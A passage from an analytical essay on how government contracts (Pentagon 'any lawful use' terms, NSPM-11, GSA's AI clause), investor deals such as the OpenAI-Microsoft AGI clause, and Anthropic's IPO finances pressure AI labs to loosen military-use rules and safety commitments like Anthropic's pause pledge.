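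"Any lawful use" conflicts with any red line stricter than the law, such as a lab's promise to keep its models out of some lawful forms of surveillance or weaponry. A lab that forbids only illegal uses can sign without difficulty. Hegseth objected to "usage policy constraints", meaning the rules in a supplier's terms, and did not say whether a refusal trained into the model counts as one. Whether it does depends on the exact contract language, which the Pentagon had not released when Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) appeared in February.

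Hegseth also wanted suppliers to be easier to replace. Programme managers must require open interfaces, so that another company can install its own component without help from the original contractor. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the Pentagon is reducing its dependence on any one lab, which weakens the bargaining position of a lab that refuses a contract term.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

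The example in the previous section assumed that a client who dislikes a red line can only withdraw its own contract. Trump removed that limit for national security work on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). To the extent the law permits, the heads of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor.

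The test covers the company's conduct in general, not just under the contract in question, so a lab that refuses a term at one agency could lose its work at the others. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report this to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump did not define a "pattern of conduct". The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal would not be enough, but a lab cannot be sure in advance. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) highlighted the termination rule as a main point for AI suppliers. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March was a harsher penalty, and a federal appeals court later backed it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

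One policy that companies must not obstruct covers control of the product after delivery. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This resembles a use condition, but it restricts the supplier rather than describing what the client is free to do.

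Under NSPM-11, a lab would need permission for a material change, which could conflict with its commitment to monitor a model after deployment and step in when something goes wrong. Many safeguards work this way. A lab may suspend an account that is misusing its model, add a filter against a new kind of attack, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the lab had to wait for permission, a known fault could remain in place. Safeguards that the lab builds in and discloses before delivery raise less difficulty, as does monitoring by government staff.

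Trump's other requirements overlap with what safety researchers want. He called for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. He also ordered agencies to draw up standard methods for testing it. The disagreement is over who controls the system once it is in use.

NSPM-11 also bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed these assurances as "lip service". The assurances do give an official who objects to an illegal programme a presidential order to cite, but they don't protect a lab that is worried about surveillance the law allows. A lab that suspects the government of breaking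 the law cannot sue on the basis of the memorandum either, because it includes the usual statement that it creates no enforceable rights.

The Pentagon's limits on its own conduct can also change after a lab has signed a contract. The main limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Trump told the department to update within 90 days and review every year. A lab that accepts "any lawful use" because the current directive reassures it is relying on a document that its client can rewrite. The lab would be safer if the contract repeated the limits it cares about.

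### Civilian contracts

Civilian agencies nearly adopted equally broad terms, then backed away from several of them. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, drafted a clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have required suppliers to license their systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026) reported that the draft mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for military contracts.

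GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under this draft, a lab would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter enforcing its own policies, but could have kept refusals trained into the model. This matters because a lab can change a filter in a day, while trained behaviour is less precise and takes longer to change.

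The draft also contained something close to a performance metric. GSA could test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chose, and suspend the system until the supplier fixed any problems. It did not have to reveal the tests. By making it harder for labs to train their models to pass, secrecy would have reduced the kind of gaming that weakened the job-training targets. It would also have made a bad score harder to dispute.

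Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a narrower version of its proposed AI contract clause on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version replaced the "any lawful" licence with one limited to the purposes and scope of each contract. It kept the requirement not to refuse, according to Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026).

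GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a single duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity replaced the detailed duties on political neutrality. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the final text but does not mention refusals, so it is unclear whether that requirement survived. GSA kept its right to test models and may now suspend one at any time.

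Some of the final terms support a safety mission. A supplier must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. It must also provide reasonable means for people to oversee the model and intervene, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. But the clause overrides a supplier's own policies and terms of service wherever they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It could therefore override a lab's red lines if the lab states them only in its usage policy.

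The clause applies to purchases in which a large language model is a material feature, and GSA planned to start adding it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in November. It is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal rules that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

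The "unbiased AI" rules apply beyond GSA. In December 2025 the White House budget office told all agencies to add them to their purchasing policies by the following March, and the Department of Energy did so in May with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the budget office's guidance as fairly limited, because it doesn't ban any model and mostly requires suppliers to explain how they built and modified their own. The guidance also exempts the Pentagon's national security systems, so the October guidance based on it may not cover the military uses where a mistake would do the most harm.

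### The case for "any lawful use"

Voters choose and can remove the officials who make the law and command the armed forces, but not the executives of an AI company. If a lab can forbid a military use that the law allows, its managers are overruling people who answer to the public, and they can change their own rule whenever they like. The White House makes a version of this argument in NSPM-11, which attributes public trust in the military to an unbroken chain of command that begins with the democratic process. The argument does not depend on trusting the present administration, because a lab with different owners could use the same veto to block an operation that most citizens supported.

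Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. If a model refuses a request in the middle of an operation, a commander who has planned around it may have no time to replace it, and people could die. Hegseth said in a January speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." If a supplier can switch off a system remotely, an enemy who broke into the company's network might be able to do the same.

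Concern about reliability is a good reason to stop a supplier from disabling or altering a system after delivery. It is a weaker reason to forbid limits that both sides know about before they sign, since a commander can plan around a known limit, such as an aircraft's range. But a model's limits are less predictable, because a filter against forbidden requests will sometimes block a permitted one, and nobody knows in advance exactly when.

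The democratic argument applies to limits agreed in advance, but its strength depends on the government's alternatives. If one lab declines to sell its model for some use, the government can go to a competitor or develop its own system, and NSPM-11 provides for both. Private companies would in effect be making policy only if every capable lab refused the same use. There are few capable labs, so the government has some reason to worry about this before it happens.

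Critics can also reply that the law is often out of date, since Congress passed most of the relevant legislation before these models existed. Where no law covers a use, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive branch's lawyers, who often work in secret. A defender of the term would say that Congress should fill the gaps and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for legislation. That argument is persuasive for disagreements about values, such as how much surveillance a free society should tolerate. It is less persuasive on whether a model is reliable enough to select targets, because the lab that built the model may know more about its faults than Congress or the Pentagon.

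## What investors, cloud partners and large customers reward

Investors and cloud companies have far more money at stake in the leading labs than the Pentagon does. Their public terms deal mostly with payment, access to technology and purchases of computing power, and much less with permitted uses.

An agreement with an investor or cloud partner can contain a performance metric even if nobody calls it one. An investor may promise a large sum but hold most of it back until the lab reaches a milestone. A partner's rights to a lab's technology may end at a defined event, which gives the lab a reason to declare the event early and the partner a reason to deny it. A lab may also commit to spending a minimum amount with a supplier, which sets no target for the lab's own results but requires it to keep finding the money.

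### Microsoft's rights and the arrival of AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It said the obvious way to raise the money was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned instead to license some of its technology to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced this clause through seven years of announcements.

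The clause protected OpenAI's mission because a company could pay for the research without owning the final result. Willison quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, parting ways with them and going back to working for humanity.

A contract that depends on AGI needs a way to determine when AGI has been achieved, and the Charter's phrase about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" is open to dispute. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The Information reported in December 2024 that under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI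 made the decision but had to apply this financial test.

Neither company has published the 2023 agreement, but a figure of that size is plausible. In early 2023, Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return, according to planning documents that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and were reported in Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*.

The companies have since revised the agreement twice.

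| Version | What would end when OpenAI reached AGI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | The same rights | OpenAI, using the profit test |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue | An independent panel of experts, after OpenAI declared AGI |
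| April 2026 (in force) | Nothing | Nobody |

The October 2025 version removed most of the original protection. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI's (2025) summary did not define. Having an expert panel decide whether AGI had arrived was an improvement, because both companies had a financial stake in the decision. OpenAI, for instance, could stop sharing its revenue once the panel agreed that it had. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, so the panel might still have had to apply the profit test.

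OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Information reported that the total is $38 billion, which neither company has confirmed.

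Neither company now has a reason under this agreement to declare early or late that AGI has been reached, which should make an honest announcement easier. But OpenAI has also given up the term that would have denied a commercial partner access to its most powerful systems. In return, it can now sell all its products through any cloud company, and since October 2025 it has been able to offer national security agencies access to its models on any cloud.

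### Why profit is a poor measure of AGI

Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* is too harsh on the reported test as a commercial term. It calls the test "patently ludicrous" on the grounds that AGI is a technical matter that people can prove or disprove by using a system. But an accountant can check a profit figure, while experts could argue for years over whether a machine outperforms humans at most work. It's also reasonable for investors to keep their rights until they have received the promised return.

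But the clause was also supposed to mark the point at which OpenAI's technology became too important for ordinary commercial control, and a profit threshold could place that point too early or too late. Companies have earned $100 billion from phones and advertising without building anything close to AGI. A chatbot with modest abilities and a billion paying users might earn as much over a decade.

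Failing to recognize AGI is the more dangerous mistake. If several labs built AGI at about the same time, competition could drive prices so low that none of them made much money. AGI would then not count as achieved under the contract, even in the middle of the race that the Charter warned about. A lab might also keep a very capable model private because it was unsafe to sell. The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, which might cover such a model, but somebody would have to estimate what an unreleased product could earn, and the test would lose its main advantage.

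Profit also arrives after a lab has to make its decisions about testing, security and whether to release a system at all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The job-training programme had a similar timing problem, although there the officials measured earnings too soon. Every dollar spent on safety also reduces profit, so by this test a more careful OpenAI would have reached AGI later than a careless one with the same technology.

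### Money released in stages

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of a funding deal for OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's legal form. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) puts the deal at up to $40 billion, with other investors expected to supply $10 billion of it. The total would drop to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure, according to the trade publication Capacity. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and SoftBank later paid the final $22.5 billion, as RTTNews reported.

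SoftBank made half the money depend on a change to the organisation responsible for OpenAI's mission, rather than on a performance metric or a use condition. SoftBank's requirement probably did not give OpenAI the idea, since The Decoder had already mentioned a planned move to for-profit status when it covered the AGI test. But it made abandoning or delaying the plan very expensive.

SoftBank's next $30 billion put less pressure on OpenAI because the payments were scheduled by date rather than tied to milestones. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) describes instalments of $10 billion, with the second paid on 1 July 2026 and the third planned for 1 October. A stock market listing could bring a payment forward.

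OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, starting with $15 billion and adding the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". According to an analysis of the deal documents by the news site GeekWire, cited in the newsletter article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Amazon must pay the $35 billion if OpenAI meets undisclosed conditions or lists its shares before 2029, but OpenAI loses it if the two companies' cloud partnership ends. OpenAI could therefore forfeit 70% of the investment if it ended the partnership over a disagreement about safety.

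One of the undisclosed conditions may concern AGI. Before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon’s $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO*. If the final contract includes this condition, OpenAI again has a large financial reason to declare AGI early.

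Amazon is also investing in Anthropic in stages. It committed another $25 billion in April 2026 and paid $5 billion of that upfront, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Staging alone doesn't show that the remaining $20 billion depends on a target, since an investor may prefer to spread its payments.

### Anthropic's customers and cloud partners

The most detailed public figures on any of these labs come from Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and an amendment filed a week later. WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026) confirms that the shares have traded there since 19 November. Anthropic sold them at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading opened at $111.50.

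Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of that total, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a customer supplying just under 10% of it would have paid about $3.3 billion, roughly 16 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's prototype contract.

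About 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. Usage is therefore a performance metric that determines what these customers pay each day, and those without long-term contracts can switch as soon as they find a rival's model better or less restrictive. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and then grew by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI. He did not blame safety measures, but the slowdown suggests that customers can respond quickly to anything that makes a model less useful.

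Large customers also have their own selection criteria. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to switch its top models off for everyone because that was the only way to comply in time with an order to block foreign nationals. Technology executives who spoke to ITPro concluded that businesses should use several suppliers, insist on the right to leave and ask how much notice they will get before a major change to a model. This is sensible advice for buyers, but it also penalises a lab that withdraws a dangerous model overnight, much as the June presidential memorandum does in national security work.

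Anthropic depends more on Amazon and Google than you would think from the customer figures. The two companies handled 47% of its sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both also own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that these relationships could cause conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power.

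In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, Amazon and Google have a kind of power over Anthropic that no single customer has. Anthropic reduces that power by using chips from several makers and by also selling through Microsoft. Reuters reported no case of Amazon or Google asking Anthropic to weaken a safeguard, so this is evidence only of what they could do.

### Fixed computing bills

Anthropic had signed contracts for about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases by the time it amended its prospectus, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nearly all of that was for computing and infrastructure, and the contracts run until 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed amount.

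Earlier reports gave lower totals and sometimes confused the dates. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) said Anthropic would spend $518 billion in the coming year, but the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), citing Reuters, spread the same sum over ten years. The longer period fits the amended prospectus, which puts $69.8 billion of the spending in the next 12 months. Even that amount is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

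About 80% of the $518 billion was in contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity. One exception is a $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

A lab that wanted to be free to slow down would prefer flexible contracts like the one with SpaceX, but these can be expensive. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter, paying much more than it does under multi-year ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that this was a main reason for the company's $567 million operating loss. Competition on price therefore favours the lab that commits furthest in advance.

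Anthropic has about $447.5 billion in computing bills due before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). To estimate roughly how much revenue it needs to pay them, the table compares steady revenue with revenue at half that level. Both cases assume that Anthropic buys no additional computing, raises no more money after its share sale, and keeps its other costs at their third-quarter level of about $7.5 billion.

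| October 2026 to December 2030, in billions of dollars | Revenue stays at third-quarter level | Revenue halves |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 288 | 144 |
| Other costs | −128 | −128 |
| Cash in hand, including the share sale | 237 | 237 |
| Available for computing | 397 | 253 |
| Computing and infrastructure bills | 447.5 | 447.5 |
| Shortfall | about 50 | about 194 |

An increase in revenue of less than a fifth from its third-quarter level would be enough to close the first gap. But Anthropic would still owe about as much again after 2030, and it would already have spent its savings.

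Managers can see from these numbers how much revenue Anthropic needs, even if no contract sets a target. The company can afford an extra month of testing on one model, particularly as it can go on selling the older ones. It can much less easily afford a long pause during which rivals take its customers. This may help to explain why, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. He also reported that its core business plan is to have AI do the research that produces better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many safety researchers regard using AI in this way as especially risky.

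Stock market investors add another measure, "run-rate revenue," which Anthropic calculates by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a year's worth of current subscriptions. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a few weeks of weak revenue could still lower the share price, which would reduce employees' wealth and make it more expensive to raise money.

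### Whether revenue pays for safety

Labs reply that commercial success makes their safety work possible. In a message on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He argued that a stronger financial position only strengthened this resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

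Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some evidence that cash helps a lab hold to its restrictions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic kept contesting the Pentagon's action in court, which would have been harder for a company with little cash. But the dispute was over a condition of use, and a lab can keep refusing to allow one use while competition still leads it to rush its releases.

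The evidence on speed is less favourable. The Korea Times pointed out that Amodei had called for AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities, yet Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. The newspaper interpreted the release as an attempt to counter OpenAI's momentum. A quick release isn't necessarily careless, but better evidence for Amodei's promise would be a finished model that Anthropic held back for safety reasons while a rival took the sales.

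Revenue has increased the money that could go to safety research. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If safety work received a constant share of that spending, it would have more than twice as much computing power, even allowing for some change in prices. The 6% figure covers only one week in July, so it doesn't establish whether the share has been constant.

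Whether a constant share is enough depends on how safety research works. If it mostly needs a certain amount of computing power and access to the best models, growth helps because a richer lab can do more of it. If the risks grow with the models' abilities, safety work has to keep up with the other 94%, and growth that raises both in proportion may not help. Anthropic's *Core views* relied mainly on the need for access, which is the stronger part of the argument.

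The claim that revenue gives a lab influence is harder to test. A lab with a large market share can show rivals that customers will accept safeguards, and governments have more reason to listen to it, but it can also push those rivals to move faster. OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about the whole argument. It took Microsoft's money in 2019 so that it would not have to build a product, and it now sells one of the best-known products in the world.

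## Rewriting the commitment

A lab can resolve a conflict between a contract and its published rule by changing the rule. It then keeps the customer and can still truthfully say that it follows its own policy. In the worked example, the lab would lower its own floor. Since January 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have loosened their rules on military use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their rules about holding back a dangerous model.

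### Telling adaptation from drift

Some rules deserve to change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers how the company tests its models for catastrophic dangers and what safeguards it uses against them. In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a history of the changes, explains that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. No customer obviously gained from the change, and a lab without customers could have made it for the same reason. It is a fair example of adaptation, in which an organisation changes its methods but keeps its purpose.

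Drift is hard to recognise in a single edit because it happens gradually. It helps to check whether the edit came before or after a contract. If the lab had already started the work, it was probably changing the rule to match. If a contract followed within months, the lab may have changed the rule to allow it. Labs rarely publish their negotiations, so dates can suggest a motive but seldom confirm it.

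Another useful test is whether the lab's stated reason would persuade a lab with a generous donor and no customers. People can usually find a respectable reason for what they already want to do, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

Finally, a replacement rule counts as stricter than the old one only if it could stop the lab from doing something it wants to do. A longer policy with more procedures may not meet this test.

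### Military use

All three companies won Pentagon prototype contracts in 2025 (OpenAI in June, the other two in July), so the last column of the table lists only other work.

| Lab and date | Old rule | New rule | Other government work around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harm to yourself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example | Cybersecurity project with a Pentagon agency, already under way |
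| Anthropic, 2024 | One usage policy, without exceptions for intelligence work | The same policy, with exceptions written into contracts with selected agencies | Sales to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud |
| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms" | Human oversight, due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Years of renewed interest in Pentagon work |

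OpenAI made its change quietly, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed it two days later. According to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, spokesperson Niko Felix said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, since everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a statement that Verdict quoted, the company added that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this.

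The DARPA project therefore came before the edit, although it may not have been a paid contract. OpenAI's wish for clarity would make sense even for a lab without customers. A ban is too broad if it stops people from repairing vulnerable software because a military agency sponsors the repair. An exception for defensive work would have solved that problem, but OpenAI removed the whole category. The old ban had ruled out use by the Pentagon, according to The Independent's *OpenAI*, so the June 2025 contract would have been hard to reconcile with it.

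OpenAI kept its ban on weapons but added no stricter rules. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the research group AI Now Institute, called the new language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. The change looks more like drift than adaptation, mainly because it went much further than OpenAI's stated reason required.

Anthropic left its general policy in place and wrote exceptions to it. It announced them in the same post as the sale of two models to the US intelligence community. The exceptions allowed selected agencies to use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained.

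These benefits would be just as real if Anthropic gave its models away, so the reason passes the second test better than OpenAI's did. The exceptions were also narrow. The 16 March version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain forbidden. The 2024 list did not mention it but gave only examples, so the addition may have made an existing ban explicit. Anthropic says it considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards and how much independent oversight it faces.

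Contract-by-contract exceptions are harder for outsiders to follow than a change to a public rule. The 2026 page lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to any government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and gives foreign intelligence only as an example. By June 2025, The Washington Times (2025) had reported that agencies would use special Claude Gov models for "operational support and strategic planning" as well as intelligence analysis, though some of that work may need no exception.

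The page also limits the exceptions to models under AI Safety Level 2, a lighter set of safeguards than the one Anthropic introduced in May 2025 for more capable models. Unless agencies were using only the less capable models, either the page was out of date or their contracts relied on terms it doesn't describe. Anthropic has since revised its general usage policy, and the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. On balance, the original exceptions look like adaptation to a new kind of customer, but there is a real risk of drift in what came later.

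Google, though not founded to make AI safe, had made the same kind of public promise. In 2018, the year it left the Pentagon's Project Maven, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed technologies the company would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics reports that they included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. The replacement, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), calls for "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence but does not name any forbidden uses.

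Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post. According to Fortune (2025), they described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments. The post did not mention the deleted promises, as another Fortune report (2025) observed.

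Somebody with no financial interest could believe that democracies need the best AI for their defence. That belief supports working with armed forces and could justify dropping the ban on weapons. It does not explain why Google needed to drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since democracies are supposed to respect those norms. The new reference to human rights partly covers such surveillance, but in a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office criticised the company's promise to "pursue AI responsibly" as vague.

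The timing also counts against Google. Its Pentagon contract came five months after it changed the rule. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Wired article whose headline describes Google as cozying up to the Pentagon, so the company had apparently wanted more of this work long before the change. Of the three military changes, Google's is the clearest case of drift, because it replaced specific limits with a standard so broad that it is hard to name a weapon it would exclude.

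### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic's most important change concerned its own pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first RSP, in September 2023, set out safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

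Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic confirmed the change to Business Insider and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
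| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. None of the promises covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. Yet OpenAI's Charter warned about this race, and the old RSP would have required Anthropic to pause even then if its safeguards were inadequate.

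No known contract required the change. Anthropic made it between the Pentagon's January strategy and its exclusion of the company in March, but the Pentagon wanted freedom to use the models, and a promise to pause training did not limit that use. Amazon committed another $25 billion two months later, with no published condition about the RSP. General competition for customers and investors is a more plausible pressure than any single deal.

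Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for rewriting its commitment. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing was not good evidence that they were dangerous either. Second, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that future models might need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft by leading states "currently not possible". Third, a lab that paused alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

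Neither the first reason nor the second has to do with money. The first supports caution as much as flexibility, and until then Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. The second is that some safeguards are difficult to put in place, but the old promise to pause was meant for cases where a lab could not do so. That difficulty explains why following the rule would have hurt, but it doesn't show that the rule was wrong.

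The third reason is the strongest, but it depends on commercial success. Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing only if that influence depends on staying near the frontier, which takes hundreds of billions of dollars. A donor-funded lab that also believed its influence depended on this would face the same problem. But a lab that believed it could do useful safety research from behind the frontier would have no reason to drop the rule.

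Some of the terms that replaced the promise are stricter. Anthropic must publish reports on the risks of all its deployed models every three to six months and explain how its precautions fall short of what it recommends for the industry. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, although this check can be no stricter than the policy.

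Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing it with outside hackers' efforts. This was demanding work, but Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding", and missing one would not have stopped a release. The new policy is therefore stricter about disclosure but only partly replaces the old rule, which mattered mostly because it had more power to stop the company.

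Critics have a good case that the rule was about to constrain Anthropic. According to Anthropic's page on the policy's history (2026), the company decided two weeks before the rewrite that its newest model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a detailed case about the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals, which Anthropic had already begun to write for its strongest models, so the old policy was not about to force an immediate pause. Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to address the problem before it reached the higher levels.

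Anthropic reached a new threshold within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic declared this earlier than current models alone would have required, although its revisions to the threshold's definition in April and July could look like attempts to avoid meeting it.

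Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident. Nothing in the table clearly required either step, because a rival was close.

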